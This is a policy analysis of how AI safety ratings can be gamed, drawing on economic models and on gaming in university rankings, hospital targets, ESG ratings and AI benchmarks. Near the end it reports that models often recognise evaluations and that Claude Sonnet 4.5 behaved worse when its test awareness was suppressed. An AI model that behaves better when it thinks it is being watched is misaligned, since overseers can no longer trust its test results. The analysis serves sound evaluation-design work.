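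We can add this to the model by making real effort harder as a developer's cosmetic effort increases. With an added penalty of 0.5 × e × g, A's real effort is 0.20 when documents count for half and 0.24 when they count for a fifth (calculated here). The weights now affect how safe A is as well as where it ranks.

Lowering the weight on documents doesn't help with work that the rating leaves out. The AI Safety Index, for example, leaves out protection against model theft. The more a good grade is worth, the more reason a lab has to move security staff to work that earns marks. Holmstrom and Milgrom use similar reasoning to explain why employers often pay a fixed wage even when they can measure output well. This is a reason not to attach very high stakes to a safety rating, such as by making government contracts depend on the grade. A rater who wants to put maximum pressure on developers has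 to believe that the indicators cover nearly everything important, or that labs will hire more people instead of moving the ones they have.

### The best weights for data that companies manipulate

If document indicators are so easy to inflate, a rater might drop them. In the two-indicator model this would be right, because the audit measures real effort perfectly and the documents add nothing. Real audits are imperfect and cover less, so documents usually still carry some information. Frankel and Kartik worked out how much weight such an indicator should get. In their model, the rater sees

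x = η + mβγ

where η is the company's true level, γ is its ability to game, m is how easy the indicator is to manipulate, and β is the weight the rater puts on it. The rater estimates the true level as βx plus a constant, so a heavier weight leads to more gaming.

In their numerical example, m is 1, and true levels and gaming ability vary equally between companies and are unrelated. A naive rater studies data from before the rating existed, finds that x matches the true level exactly, and chooses a weight of 1. Companies then start gaming, which makes the data less reliable. If the rater keeps refitting the weight to the latest data, it settles at 0.68, where it fits the data that companies produce in response to it. The most accurate weight is lower, at 0.59.

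| Weight | How the rater arrives at it | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ignores the indicator and gives everyone the average | 1.00 |
| 1 | Trusts data from before the rating existed | 1.00 |
| 0.68 | Keeps refitting to new data | 0.32 |
| 0.59 | Commits in advance to the best weight | 0.29 |

We calculated the errors in the table from Frankel and Kartik's formula. In this example, a naive rater does no better than one who ignores the documents. Most of the gain comes from recognising that companies respond at all. The final step, from 0.68 to 0.59, adds much less, though Frankel and Kartik find that it can matter a great deal in other cases.

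That last step works because 0.68 is already the best fit to the current data. Going slightly below it makes the estimates hardly any worse, while the reduction in gaming makes the data noticeably better. But the rater then has to keep the weight at 0.59, even though the best fit to the new data will be 0.74. A rater of AI labs could easily make the mistake of giving documents more weight after a few editions in which they had matched practice well, partly because they didn't count for much.

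As with A and B, the rating loses accuracy because companies differ in how well they game the indicator. If all companies inflated it equally, the rater could subtract the same amount from each. The harm is also smaller when the companies with better practices are better at gaming too, because gaming then exaggerates real differences. This is plausible for AI developers, since a large lab can afford both a strong testing team and a strong policy team, but it would be a poor assumption for a company that hires policy writers instead of testers.

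*Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) extends the problem to several indicators that a rater combines into one score. The best score gives some indicators less weight, and others more, than a statistician would after seeing the data. The extra weight is necessary because readers see only the total. If the rater lowered every weight, readers would learn to scale the scores back up, and the incentive to game would return.

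In one of Ball's examples, two indicators are equally accurate before anyone games them, so each should get half the weight. If companies then differ twice as much in their ability to inflate the second as the first, the best split becomes about 56 to 44 in favour of the first (calculated here from Ball's equations). An indicator that some companies can easily inflate should therefore count for less, but it can still deserve a substantial weight.

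Readers can be better off seeing only the total, which is awkward for anyone who wants raters to publish more. If readers see every indicator, they respond to each in the way that seems best once they have seen it, and companies game accordingly. In the same example, though, hiding the indicators reduces readers' error by well under 1% (calculated here). That benefit is tiny compared with what the public would lose, including the ability to tell a developer's promises from its test results.

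Both papers examine how to judge companies accurately, and treat gaming purely as noise that makes this harder. Many raters also want to push developers to do more. Frankel and Kartik acknowledge that their advice could reverse if the rater values the behaviour that the weight encourages. If writing a detailed safety framework makes a lab think harder about its risks, a heavy weight on frameworks might be worth some loss of accuracy.

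### Which ratings can reward real work?

Kleinberg and Raghavan ask whether a rating can get developers to do real work at all. Their example is a class with a test and homework. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each, while an hour of cheating on the test adds 3 points to the test alone, and an hour of copying answers adds 3 points to the homework alone. On either piece of work by itself, dishonesty earns more points than studying. But if each counts for half the final grade, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the grade and an hour of cheating or copying adds only 1.5, so the student's best choice is to study.

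The student's best choice depends on the weights. If the test counts for 80%, an hour of cheating adds 2.4 points and an hour of studying still adds 2, so the student cheats. Studying remains the best choice as long as neither piece of work counts for more than two-thirds (calculated here). Similarly, a lab might find it quicker to polish its framework than to improve its safeguards, and quicker to train its model on the benchmark than to make it safer in general. If better safeguards would raise both scores, weighting the two about equally could still make real improvement worthwhile, even though a developer can game each indicator separately.

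This doesn't always work. If an hour of studying added only 1 point to each piece of work, the student could match it with a third of an hour of cheating and a third of an hour of copying, and have time left over. No choice of weights would then make studying worthwhile.

A more elaborate formula, such as a geometric mean instead of an ordinary average, wouldn't help either. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that whenever a rule that gives higher scores for better indicator results can induce a given mix of effort, some weighted average can too. A rater whose indicators all reward tricks more than work therefore has to change the indicators.

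The proof assumes that the rater knows how each kind of effort affects each indicator, which nobody knows precisely for an AI lab. It also assumes a fixed amount of effort, so the rating can redirect effort but not increase it. Finally, it assumes that everyone always wants a higher score, whereas *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) considers people who want to be reasonably sure of passing a threshold. Letter grades can give developers a similar goal. OpenAI is 0.02 of a point short of a C+, so if it cares only about the letter, it has a strong reason to gain those 0.02 points and much less reason to gain another 0.1.

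### Should the weights be secret?

Every result so far assumes that developers know how the rater will score them. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service shouldn't know what their exam would cover, so that they would have to study everything it might cover. In 2004 Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood made a similar case for unpredictable assessment of English hospitals. U.S. News, which ranks American law schools, has said it intends to disclose fewer details of its method.

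*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) examines when hiding the weights in an incentive scheme reduces gaming. In its model, an employer wants balanced effort on two tasks, but the worker finds one of them easier and the employer doesn't know which. If the worker knows how much weight each task carries, he puts too much effort into his easier task. So the employer announces two possible sets of weights, one favouring each task, and picks one at random without telling the worker which.

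Suppose Birch can divide 10 units of effort between testing and governance, and the weights are equally likely to be 80/20 or 20/80. If it puts everything into testing, it scores either 8 or 2. If it splits its effort evenly, it scores 5 either way. The average is 5 in both cases, so a developer that dislikes risk will split its effort. A developer that cares only about the average has no reason to split, and will put everything into testing if testing is even slightly easier for it. Ball likewise finds that random weights don't help when companies are indifferent to risk, because the weights add noise to the scores without reducing gaming.

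Secrecy therefore depends on developers disliking risk. Ederer and colleagues find that it can work better than openness when the worker only slightly prefers one task to the other, or when the worker is very averse to risk and the employer can measure results precisely. Openness works better if the worker isn't averse enough to risk, if the employer already knows which task is easier, or if balance between the tasks isn't very valuable. Workers also want higher pay for accepting the risk that secrecy creates. A rater doesn't pay developers, but a developer that thinks its grade depends on luck may stop answering the survey.

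AI labs may well fear a failing grade more than they hope for a good one, which would favour keeping the weights secret. The AI Safety Index already does this to some extent, since its reviewers weight the indicators within each domain as they see fit and their grades stay confidential. But averaging over reviewers removes much of the uncertainty, so a developer could plan for equal weights. If each of seven reviewers were independently and equally likely to put 80% or 20% of the weight on testing, the average would typically be within about 11 points of 50% (calculated here), compared with 30 points for a single reviewer.

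Kleinberg and Raghavan object that people can infer a secret rule from its results, and that insiders then have an advantage over outsiders. A large lab with former colleagues on a panel can probably guess the weights better than a newcomer in another country. Ball notes that if developers have different ideas of what counts, their gaming could become more uneven and the scores less accurate.

AI models may also make secret formulas easier to guess. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 how people should divide their effort to raise their scores, without giving the models the exact scoring formula. In most settings, the advice raised scores about as much as the responses a standard theoretical model predicts. Sometimes the suggested effort outweighed the benefit, but a lab with a large budget might accept that.

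The other objection is that secrecy stops good developers as well as bad ones from using the rating, because a lab that wants to improve needs to know what the rater considers important. The public also can't check weights it can't see. A secret formula would have made it much harder for Rush University Medical Center to find the imbalance in the hospital star ratings.

These objections apply most strongly to the indicators and weights, and hardly at all to individual test questions. A developer that learns from a published description that a benchmark covers help with cyberattacks can make its model safer without seeing the exact requests. Even the unseen exam that Bevan and Hood recommended as a model has a syllabus. A rater could publish the indicators and domain weights in advance, keep the test questions secret, and publish the reviewers' own weights after grading. With the AI Safety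 Index, those weights would still give developers a good idea of the next edition's, since most of the panel had served before. That drawback seems acceptable because publishing the weights lets readers see how the panel reached its grades.

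## Forms of gaming found in universities, hospitals, sustainability ratings and AI benchmarks

By 2014 Moshe Porat, dean of Temple University's business school in Philadelphia, and two colleagues had reverse-engineered the U.S. News ranking method without a published formula, according to the Third Circuit's *United States of America v. Moshe Porat* (2023). They then gamed the rankings by sending U.S. News false data. Lying is the simplest way to game a rating, but researchers have found several others in older ratings, and most of them require no false statements.

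### False reporting

When a rater relies on figures that institutions report about themselves, an institution can raise its score by changing them. Temple's business school stated that all its online MBA students had taken the GMAT, an admissions test, when the real share was much lower. It also misreported students' debts and earlier grades. The online MBA rose from ninth in 2014 to first in 2015 and stayed there for four years. The part-time MBA climbed from 53rd to 20th, then 16th, then 7th, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Temple Business School Dean Sentenced to Over One Year in Prison*.

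The lie helped enrolment in the two programmes grow from 221 to 530 in three years, and the government estimated that the additional students brought in nearly $40 million in tuition. The deception ended in January 2018, when an article mentioned the 100% figure and other administrators at the school knew that it was wrong. When U.S. News ranked the two programmes again, both came 41st. A court sentenced Porat to 14 months in prison, and in 2025 the US Supreme Court declined to review the conviction (*Supreme Court won’t review the fraud conviction of former dean of Temple*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

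Columbia University's case is less clear-cut. It had risen from 18th in the U.S. News ranking in 1988 to second when Thaddeus (2022), a mathematician at the university, checked its figures. *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia's U.S. News Ranking* compares what Columbia told U.S. News with what it published elsewhere or told the government.

| Item | Weight in the ranking | Figure given to U.S. News | Thaddeus's figure |
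|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate classes with fewer than 20 students | 8% for class size as a whole | 82.5% | 62.7% to 66.9% |
| Full-time faculty with the highest degree in their field | 3% | 100% | 96% at most |
| Faculty who are full-time | 1% | 96.5% | 74.1% |
| Students per faculty member | 1% | 6 | 8 to 11 |

For class sizes, he built a spreadsheet of every relevant course from Columbia's online directory. He couldn't tell which of 939 graduate-level classes included undergraduates, so he calculated the share once with all of them and once with none. The true figure probably lay between the two results, and 82.5% was far outside that range.

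Columbia later conceded part of this in *Provost Mary Boyce Announces Release of Two Common Data Sets* (2022), which blamed "outdated and/or incorrect methodologies" and gave new figures of 57% for small classes and 95.3% for faculty with the highest degree. Columbia sent U.S. News no data that year, and its rank fell to 18th. Thaddeus called it "ridiculous" to conclude that Columbia was now the 18th best university in the country, according to Fortune's *Columbia University ranking scandal raises questions over sky-high value of Ivy League* (2022). In 2025 Columbia agreed to pay $9 million to settle a student lawsuit over the data, according to Reuters' *Columbia to pay $9 million to settle lawsuit over US News college* (2025).

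Universities that followed the rules were at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone at Columbia meant to mislead. Thaddeus found that all of the top ten universities appeared to leave graduate students out of the student-faculty ratio, contrary to the guidelines, while many less prestigious universities counted them.

A study of American nursing homes gives a rough estimate of how common false reporting is, which scandals can't show. CMS, the agency that issues the hospital star ratings, also rates nursing homes from one to five stars. Inspections set the initial rating, and two self-reported measures could then raise or lower it. A home with three stars from its inspection could reach five this way, according to Brookings' *Five star ratings for sub par service*.

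In *Winning at All Costs*, Han, Yaraghi and Gopal (2018) studied 1,219 nursing homes in California from 2009 to 2013. According to the NIHCM Foundation's *Do Nursing Homes Inflate Their Medicare Star Ratings by Self-Reporting Overly Positive* (2017), they built a statistical model from homes that showed no sign of inflating their scores, then used it to predict the highest rating each of the other homes could be expected to reach. They counted a home as a likely inflator if its actual rating was higher than predicted. Chief Healthcare Executive reports that between 6% and 8.5% of homes were likely inflators. This evidence is indirect, because an unusually good home might also beat its prediction, and a home that exaggerated only a little would go undetected.

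The temptation to game a rating is probably strongest near a cut-off. Ody-Brasier's *Under pressure* found that when the nursing hours required for each star changed, nursing homes at risk of losing a star tended to report higher staffing.

An AI developer could tell a rater that outside testers had 30 days with a model when they had only ten.

### Selecting cases

A surgeon can lower their death rate by operating better or by turning away the patients most likely to die. Suppose a surgeon operates on 80 healthier patients, of whom 1% die, and 20 sicker ones, of whom 6% die. The overall death rate is 2%. If the surgeon turns away half of the sicker patients, the rate drops to about 1.6%, even though the surgery hasn't improved. Raters try to adjust for how ill patients are, but they can only use what is in the records, and the surgeon usually knows more about the patients than the records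 show.

New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for heart bypass surgery in December 1990, and Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) uses national records of elderly patients from 1987 to 1994 to compare the change in these two states with the change elsewhere. It measures how ill patients were by the amount of hospital care they had needed in the year before. After the report cards appeared, illness among bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania fell by 3.7% to 5.3% relative to other states, but illness among heart attack patients did not.

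The study's key evidence came from heart attack patients. Hospitals have little choice about admitting them, so selection can't distort the results for this group. If surgeons had really improved, these patients as a whole should have done better, because many of them need bypass surgery.

Deaths among heart attack patients as a whole didn't fall under the report cards, and patients who were already in poor health did worse. Hospitals became more cautious about operating on these patients and slower to do so, and the share who returned to hospital with heart failure rose by about two percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. The report cards looked successful only among bypass patients, whose deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point. Earlier studies of New York had found much the same for that group.

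The report cards' one clear benefit was that more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals. Dranove and colleagues still concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run. They had at most four years of data from after publication began, and said that the long-run benefits might be large.

Later studies do find benefits. David Cutler, Robert Huckman and Mary Beth Landrum (2004), in *The Role of Information in Medical Markets*, found that New York hospitals flagged for high death rates lost some of their healthier patients to competitors and then improved. Jonathan Kolstad (2013), in *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic*, found that learning how they compared with their peers improved Pennsylvania surgeons' performance about four times as much as the prospect of gaining or losing patients did. Both studies adjust for how ill patients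 were, but if the adjustment is incomplete, some of the apparent improvement may still come from patient selection.

An AI developer could select cases by sending outside testers only the models that it expects to do well.

### Meeting a target and missing its purpose

An organisation can also meet a target honestly but defeat its purpose. England's public health service provides many examples. From 2001 the government gave each hospital and ambulance service a star rating based on about 50 targets, and managers of those that did badly risked losing their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) collects what inspectors, auditors and a parliamentary committee found about the results.

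From 1996, ambulances were supposed to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some services managed only about 40%. Performance jumped once the target counted heavily towards star ratings, and by early 2003 even the worst service reported nearly 70%.

Some gaming takes the form of false reporting. Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. When a service records its times honestly, the number of calls answered in each successive interval tails off gradually. The doctored records had a spike at eight minutes and a sudden drop just after it.

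Services could also improve their results without falsifying records. Some allegedly moved their depots from the countryside into towns, where they could reach more people in time, while everyone else waited longer. The definition of a life-threatening emergency was also open to interpretation, and the share of emergency calls that services put in that category ranged from under 10% to over 50%.

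Hospitals had to deal with emergency patients within four hours. Some kept patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of meeting the target, so those ambulances couldn't answer other calls. At one large hospital, staff met the target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years.

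Yet waiting times fell. By March 2003 almost nobody in England was officially waiting more than a year for planned hospital treatment, compared with 10% of those on the list in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. None of the other three had star ratings. Bevan and Hood cautioned that nobody knew how much of the improvement was genuine, because there was no systematic audit of the figures.

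Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, settled much of the doubt about whether the targets reduced waits. They compared changes in waiting times in England and Scotland, which had the same kind of health service but no targets. The share of patients facing long waits fell in England relative to Scotland in both published and unpublished data, though the size of the difference depended on which data they used.

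The University of Bristol's *Do Waiting time targets work?* found that shorter waits that weren't the focus of the policy also fell, which suggests that hospitals did not simply move effort from other patients to those the target covered. Further work with data on English hospitals found no apparent decline in other aspects of patient care. Averages like these could still hide a local disaster such as the one at the eye clinic. The government kept tightening the target, from a maximum wait of 18 months in 2000 to 18 weeks in 2008, according to OHE's *You Don’t Always Get What You Want*.

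An AI developer could give testers the full 30 days that a rater asks for, but limit their queries so tightly that they can't finish their work.

### Moving the activity outside the boundary

Every rating has a boundary around what it counts, and an organisation can improve its score by moving something across it. Suppose a company owns three factories that emit 100, 20 and 20 tonnes of a pollutant a year. If it sells the largest emitter to a buyer who keeps running it as before, the company's emissions fall from 140 tonnes to 40, but total emissions stay the same.

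In *Sustainability or Greenwashing*, Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025) tracked American industrial plants using Environmental Protection Agency data (Gies College of Business, 2025). They found that companies under environmental pressure sold polluting plants to companies that faced less of it, and that pollution did not decline after the sales. Many buyers were the seller's own suppliers, customers or joint-venture partners, so the seller could keep doing business with a plant it was no longer responsible for. Sellers then promoted their environmental policies to investors, and their ESG ratings rose.

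In a research brief, Duchin and colleagues report that most of these effects occurred only when the plant sold was a polluting one. This makes it less likely that selling any plant would have the same effects, for example by making a company simpler to run. The researchers conclude that ESG raters fail to recognise that selling polluting plants doesn't reduce pollution.

Whether the raters made a mistake depends on what they were trying to measure. A company that sells a dirty plant faces fewer fines and lower compliance costs, so its financial risk rating should improve. The same improvement would be wrong in a rating of its environmental impact.

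Columbia's ranking also benefited from a U.S. News rule that left transfer students out of graduation rates. More than 30% of Columbia's new undergraduates in 2020 had transferred from other universities. Excluding transfer students, 96% of Columbia's students graduated within six years, which put it sixth in the country on that measure. Thaddeus calculated that including them would have lowered the rate to 92% and put Columbia 26th. The 96% figure was accurate, and Columbia had not written the rule. But the rule gave Columbia little reason to help transfer students graduate, and only 85% of them did so within six years.

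How spending is divided between categories can matter as much as what is counted at all. Spending per student made up 10% of the U.S. News ranking, which counted every dollar spent on teaching but only about a third of each dollar that Columbia spent on research. Columbia told the government it had spent $3.1 billion on teaching in a year, more than Harvard, Yale and Princeton combined. Its own financial statements put teaching and educational administration at about $2.1 billion and listed another $1.2 billion for patient care, a category that didn't appear in its report to the government. Thaddeus inferred that Columbia had reported a large part of its patient care spending as teaching.

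An AI developer could use its most dangerous model only inside the company, where a rating of released models wouldn't count it.

### Disclosure in place of performance

If a rater gives marks for publishing information, a company can earn them by writing more. The clearest sign of this in ESG ratings is that large companies tend to score well. *The Influence of Firm Size on the ESG Score* (Drempetic, Klein and Zwergel, 2020) found that one major rater's scores tended to be higher for companies that were larger, had more resources for providing data, and had more data available about them. A large company can pay a department to answer raters' questions, while a small one with cleaner factories may leave most of them blank.

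This pattern doesn't prove the ratings are wrong, because large companies may have better policies. Actual pollution is a better test. The Kleinman Center's *Mitigating climate change through green investments* reports that many large firms get high environmental scores without necessarily reducing their pollution, or even their emissions per unit of revenue. Some firms scored higher while shrinking.

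An AI developer could double the length of the safety report that it publishes with each model while running the same tests as before.

### AI benchmarks

AI developers have competed on public capability benchmarks for much longer than on safety ratings, and some of the same forms of gaming have appeared in those benchmarks.

Selection is the best-documented form of gaming. On Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard now called LMArena, users vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers, and the votes determine each model's score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that a few large developers could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked best. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models.

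Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because each score contains some luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. If luck typically moves a score by 10 points either way, the best of 27 equally good versions will score about 20 points too high on average, and the best of two about 6 points too high (calculated here). Developers that can submit more versions therefore tend to get more inflated scores.

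The leaderboard's operators replied that any developer could test models before release. The effect of luck on a score fades as new votes come in after publication, but developers also learn from private testing which style of answer voters like, and that advantage doesn't fade. In April 2025 Meta advertised second place for a version of Llama 4 that it had tuned for conversation. TechCrunch reported that the version Meta had released came 32nd when it was added to the leaderboard.

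A developer could do the same with safety benchmarks by running several of them on many versions of a model and reporting only the best result.

Another problem is that a safety benchmark may mostly measure how capable a model is. In *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren and colleagues (2024) combined the results of several ordinary capability tests into one score for each of several dozen models, then checked how closely each safety benchmark tracked that score. For well-known tests of truthfulness and moral judgement, the correlation was about 0.8. A developer can show "safety progress" on such a benchmark by building a more capable model, without doing any work on safety. Other measures, such as whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, had little correlation with capability.

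A benchmark with a high correlation is still useful, since people are better off with a truthful model however it became truthful, but a rater could wrongly credit the developer with safety work. The models in that study are now very old, but a rater can repeat the check on any new benchmark. The refusal tests that Artificial Analysis introduced this December would be a good candidate, because telling a harmful request from a harmless one on the same subject takes some understanding.

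An AI model may recognise that it is being tested, a newer problem with no close parallel in hospitals or universities. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 conversations and task records, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Shown one test and one real case, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Those models are more than a year old, and current ones are probably better at it.

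Recognising a test matters only if it changes the model's behaviour, and some evidence suggests it can. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals of test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model misbehaved more in some of their tests, which means its normal results on those tests had been somewhat too good.

This needn't be deliberate gaming by the developer. A model that trains on many artificial scenarios may learn what they look like and how to behave in them. But a developer could exploit this by training a model heavily on scenarios that resemble a rater's tests and doing little about its behaviour elsewhere. The effect would be similar to that of the English ambulance target, except that the rater would have no spike at eight minutes to look for.

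### How often did ratings also bring improvement?

Of the older ratings in this section, the English waiting-time targets have the best evidence of real improvement, because Scotland shows what would probably have happened without them. Heart surgery report cards have the next best evidence. They harmed the sickest patients early on, but there is some evidence that surgery later improved. It is unclear how much of the rise in nursing homes' self-reported scores was genuine. In the university cases and the sales of polluting plants, there is no sign that the rating improved what it was supposed to measure.

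That isn't a success rate for ratings in general, because researchers tend to study ratings where they suspect gaming, and universities that count their classes correctly are rarely written about.

The studies that looked at many organisations found gaming in a minority of them. Bevan and Hood put the range at 7% to 33% in the English studies, and the estimate for Californian nursing homes was 6% to 8.5%. These are probably underestimates, because they include only what investigators could detect. They also cover only some forms of gaming. An auditor can find a doctored waiting list, but can't easily tell whether a surgeon declined a risky patient to protect a rating or for a good medical reason.

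The English waiting-time targets probably worked partly because a shorter wait is good for patients whatever the manager's motive. Small classes and a high ESG score are only signs of something else that people want. By the same reasoning, a safety rating is more likely to bring real improvement if it rewards things that protect people directly, such as fixing the flaws that outside testers find before a model's release. Rewarding the length of a safety report is much less likely to help.

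A rating can bring improvement on average and still do serious harm in areas it doesn't measure. England's hospital waiting lists got shorter while patients at one eye clinic went blind, which waiting-time figures would not have shown. Such unmeasured harm is a greater worry for AI developers than it was for hospitals, because a single neglected danger could affect far more people than one clinic treats.

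## Score changes between editions: did the practice change or the measure?

The researchers who studied English waiting times had years of records and could use Scotland as a comparison. Readers of AI safety ratings usually have only the scores from two editions. If Birch scored 60 last year and 50 this year, it may have become less careful, or the rater may have changed what it measures.

### Why a score changes

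| Source of the change | Example | Is the developer less safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | Birch cuts outside testing from 30 days to 10 | Probably |
| Disclosure | Birch takes its whistleblowing policy off its website but still follows it | Not directly |
| Indicators | The rater adds an indicator on military work | No |
| Reviewers | A strict expert replaces a lenient one | No |
| Set of companies | Three careless developers join and pull down the industry average | No |
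| Passage of time | Birch runs last year's tests on a much more capable model | Possibly |

The last row is the hardest to classify. Birch is doing what it did before, but tests that were good enough for a weak model may miss the dangers of a strong one. A rater with an absolute standard should then lower the grade, and readers should know that the lower grade doesn't mean Birch cut back on testing.

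### Three ways to compare editions

The simplest tool for telling a change in practice from a change in the measure is a frozen core, a set of indicators that the rater keeps word for word and scores separately in every edition. It allows a clean comparison between editions, but only of the practices it covers, and developers have years to learn how to game it.

A rater that changes its method can rescore last year's evidence with the new method. Alternatively, it can score this year's evidence with both methods and publish both sets of scores side by side for one edition.

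| | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's evidence | 60 | 45 |
| This year's evidence | 66 | 50 |

Birch's headline score fell from 60 to 50 because the scoring method changed. Birch improved by 6 points on the old method and by 5 on the new one, but the change of method lowered its score by 15 or 16 points, depending on whether the earlier or later edition's practices are used for the comparison.

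Publishing both series is usually easier than rescoring, because staff are already collecting evidence and can ask the old questions along with the new ones. When last year's evidence is rescored, it may contain nothing about a new indicator because nobody asked, so the rescored figure is too low and the progress since then looks too large.

A panel needs one more check, because its experts can become stricter and new ones can join. The rater could mix a few of last year's evidence sheets, with the dates removed, with this year's. If the panel grades them lower than last year's panel did, its standard has probably risen.

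None of these tools can distinguish a change in practice from a change in disclosure, since a newly published policy looks the same whether it is new or ten years old. The rater has to ask the developer when the practice began and request proof of the date.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Stanford's Transparency Index, which began in 2023, has the longest record of any rating of AI developers. It gives one point for each of 100 items that a company discloses about its main model, including the data and computing power used to build it and how people use it. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025.

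For the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, the researchers searched for public information themselves. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and 14 did. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) recounts that those reports made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators per company, which explains much of the 21-point rise in scores. Companies did become more open, but they could have done so without changing how they worked. Several earned points, for example, by clarifying that they used no human labour to create training data.

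In the 2025 edition, only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, while 55 were new and 36 were revised, split or merged versions of old ones. Some became stricter. A company could previously earn a point for describing its model's capabilities in very general terms, but now it had to list the ones it had specifically trained for. A few became more lenient, because a company could now earn a point by admitting that it lacked some information and naming the supplier that had it.

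The set of companies rated also changed. The average for the nine rated in both 2024 and 2025 fell by only about 6 points, from 55 to 49. The other 11 points of the overall fall came from companies leaving and joining. The five that left had averaged about 63, and the four that joined (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged under 22 (calculated here).

Even the 6 points are hard to interpret, because Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Among the seven companies that wrote their own reports both times, the average fell by less than 2 points (calculated here), although IBM gained 31 points and Meta lost 29.

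Scores seem to depend heavily on who writes the report. In 2025 the seven companies that prepared their own reports averaged 54, and the six whose reports the researchers prepared averaged 25 (calculated here). Companies can reveal things that no outsider could find, but those willing to write a report may also be more open to begin with. Wan and colleagues checked this with six indicators that depend on inherently public facts, such as whether anyone can download the model. The companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 out of 6 on these, and the others averaged 3.5. The first group is therefore somewhat more open, but probably not twice as open. Companies could also respond to their initial scores, and this raised final scores by almost 10 points on average.

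Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* does tell readers to bear the new criteria in mind, but the averages alone can't support its title. The better evidence is a list of things that companies used to disclose and no longer do:

- AI21 Labs had published the size of its training data, along with the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training.
- OpenAI had named its cloud provider, Microsoft Azure, and described how it enforced its usage policies.
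- Meta had given the number of chips it trained on and listed the kinds of request its model should refuse. It released no technical report at all for Llama 4.

These disclosures concern different models, since the Index scores whichever model is a company's flagship at the time. This affected Mistral, which lost a point because anyone could download its 2024 flagship but not its 2025 one. But a company that says less about a newer model has still chosen to do so, and a change of indicators can't explain that choice.

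### Meta up two places, xAI down three

The Future of Life Institute listed "Meta improves and xAI deteriorates" as a key finding in Summer 2026, based on the companies' changes in rank. The Winter 2025 scores support a different interpretation of those changes.

| Developer | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change in score | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (1st) | 2.66 (1st) | −0.01 | Both times |
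| OpenAI | 2.31 (2nd) | 2.28 (2nd) | −0.03 | Both times |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (3rd) | 2.01 (3rd) | −0.07 | Both times |
| xAI | 1.17 (4th) | 0.65 (7th) | −0.52 | Winter only |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (5th) | 0.88 (5th) | −0.24 | Both times |
| Meta | 1.10 (6th) | 1.32 (4th) | +0.22 | Summer only |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (7th) | 0.47 (8th) | −0.55 | Neither time |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (8th) | 0.87 (6th) | −0.11 | Neither time |

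In the winter, only 0.07 of a point separated fourth place from sixth, which is well within what a different panel might have produced. Meta's old score of 1.10 would also have been enough for fourth place in the summer, so it would have climbed two places without improving at all. Alibaba Cloud climbed two places while its score fell. DeepSeek's score fell slightly more than xAI's, but it dropped only one place and didn't make the headline. (DeepMind's score also fell by more than OpenAI's, although only OpenAI lost a letter.)

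The changes in score are more informative than the ranks, but the index itself also changed between editions. Mistral joined but came last, so it didn't affect the other companies' ranks. Two reviewers left the panel and one joined. The institute also added two indicators to Current Harms, one on how companies respond to serious incidents and one on military use. The other 35 indicators stayed, so the index has nearly a fixed set, but reviewers grade whole domains, so nobody can work out what the Current Harms grades would have been without the new indicators.

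We can still put limits on their effect. In the winter edition, the Future of Life Institute printed a number for every domain grade and always rounded down to get the letter. The summer edition has only letters, but if the institute used the same rule, each letter corresponds to a range of numbers. The calculations below use those ranges.

xAI already had an F in Current Harms in the winter, with a score of 0.57. Even if it now has a zero, that explains less than 0.1 of its 0.52-point fall. The new indicators therefore can't be the main cause. This also shows a weakness in the scale. By the time reviewers marked xAI down for the sexual images that Grok produced, the company had almost no marks left to lose in the domain where that counts.

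Between 0.23 and 0.40 of xAI's fall came from Governance & Accountability and Information Sharing, the two domains where the survey matters most. In the winter, xAI had no public whistleblowing policy, but its survey answers described who oversaw reports, how investigations stayed independent and how the company protected staff. In the summer it didn't answer the survey, so outsiders can't tell whether the policy is still in force. If xAI had kept its winter scores in these two domains, it would have been about level with or ahead of Z.ai, which came fifth.

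But the missing survey may not explain the whole drop in those domains. DeepSeek's total fell just as far, even though it didn't answer the survey in either edition. Reviewers also gave other reasons for marking xAI down, including "gaping holes" in its risk assessment and its silence on most policy questions. xAI has become less open and may have become less safe, but the scores don't separate the two changes.

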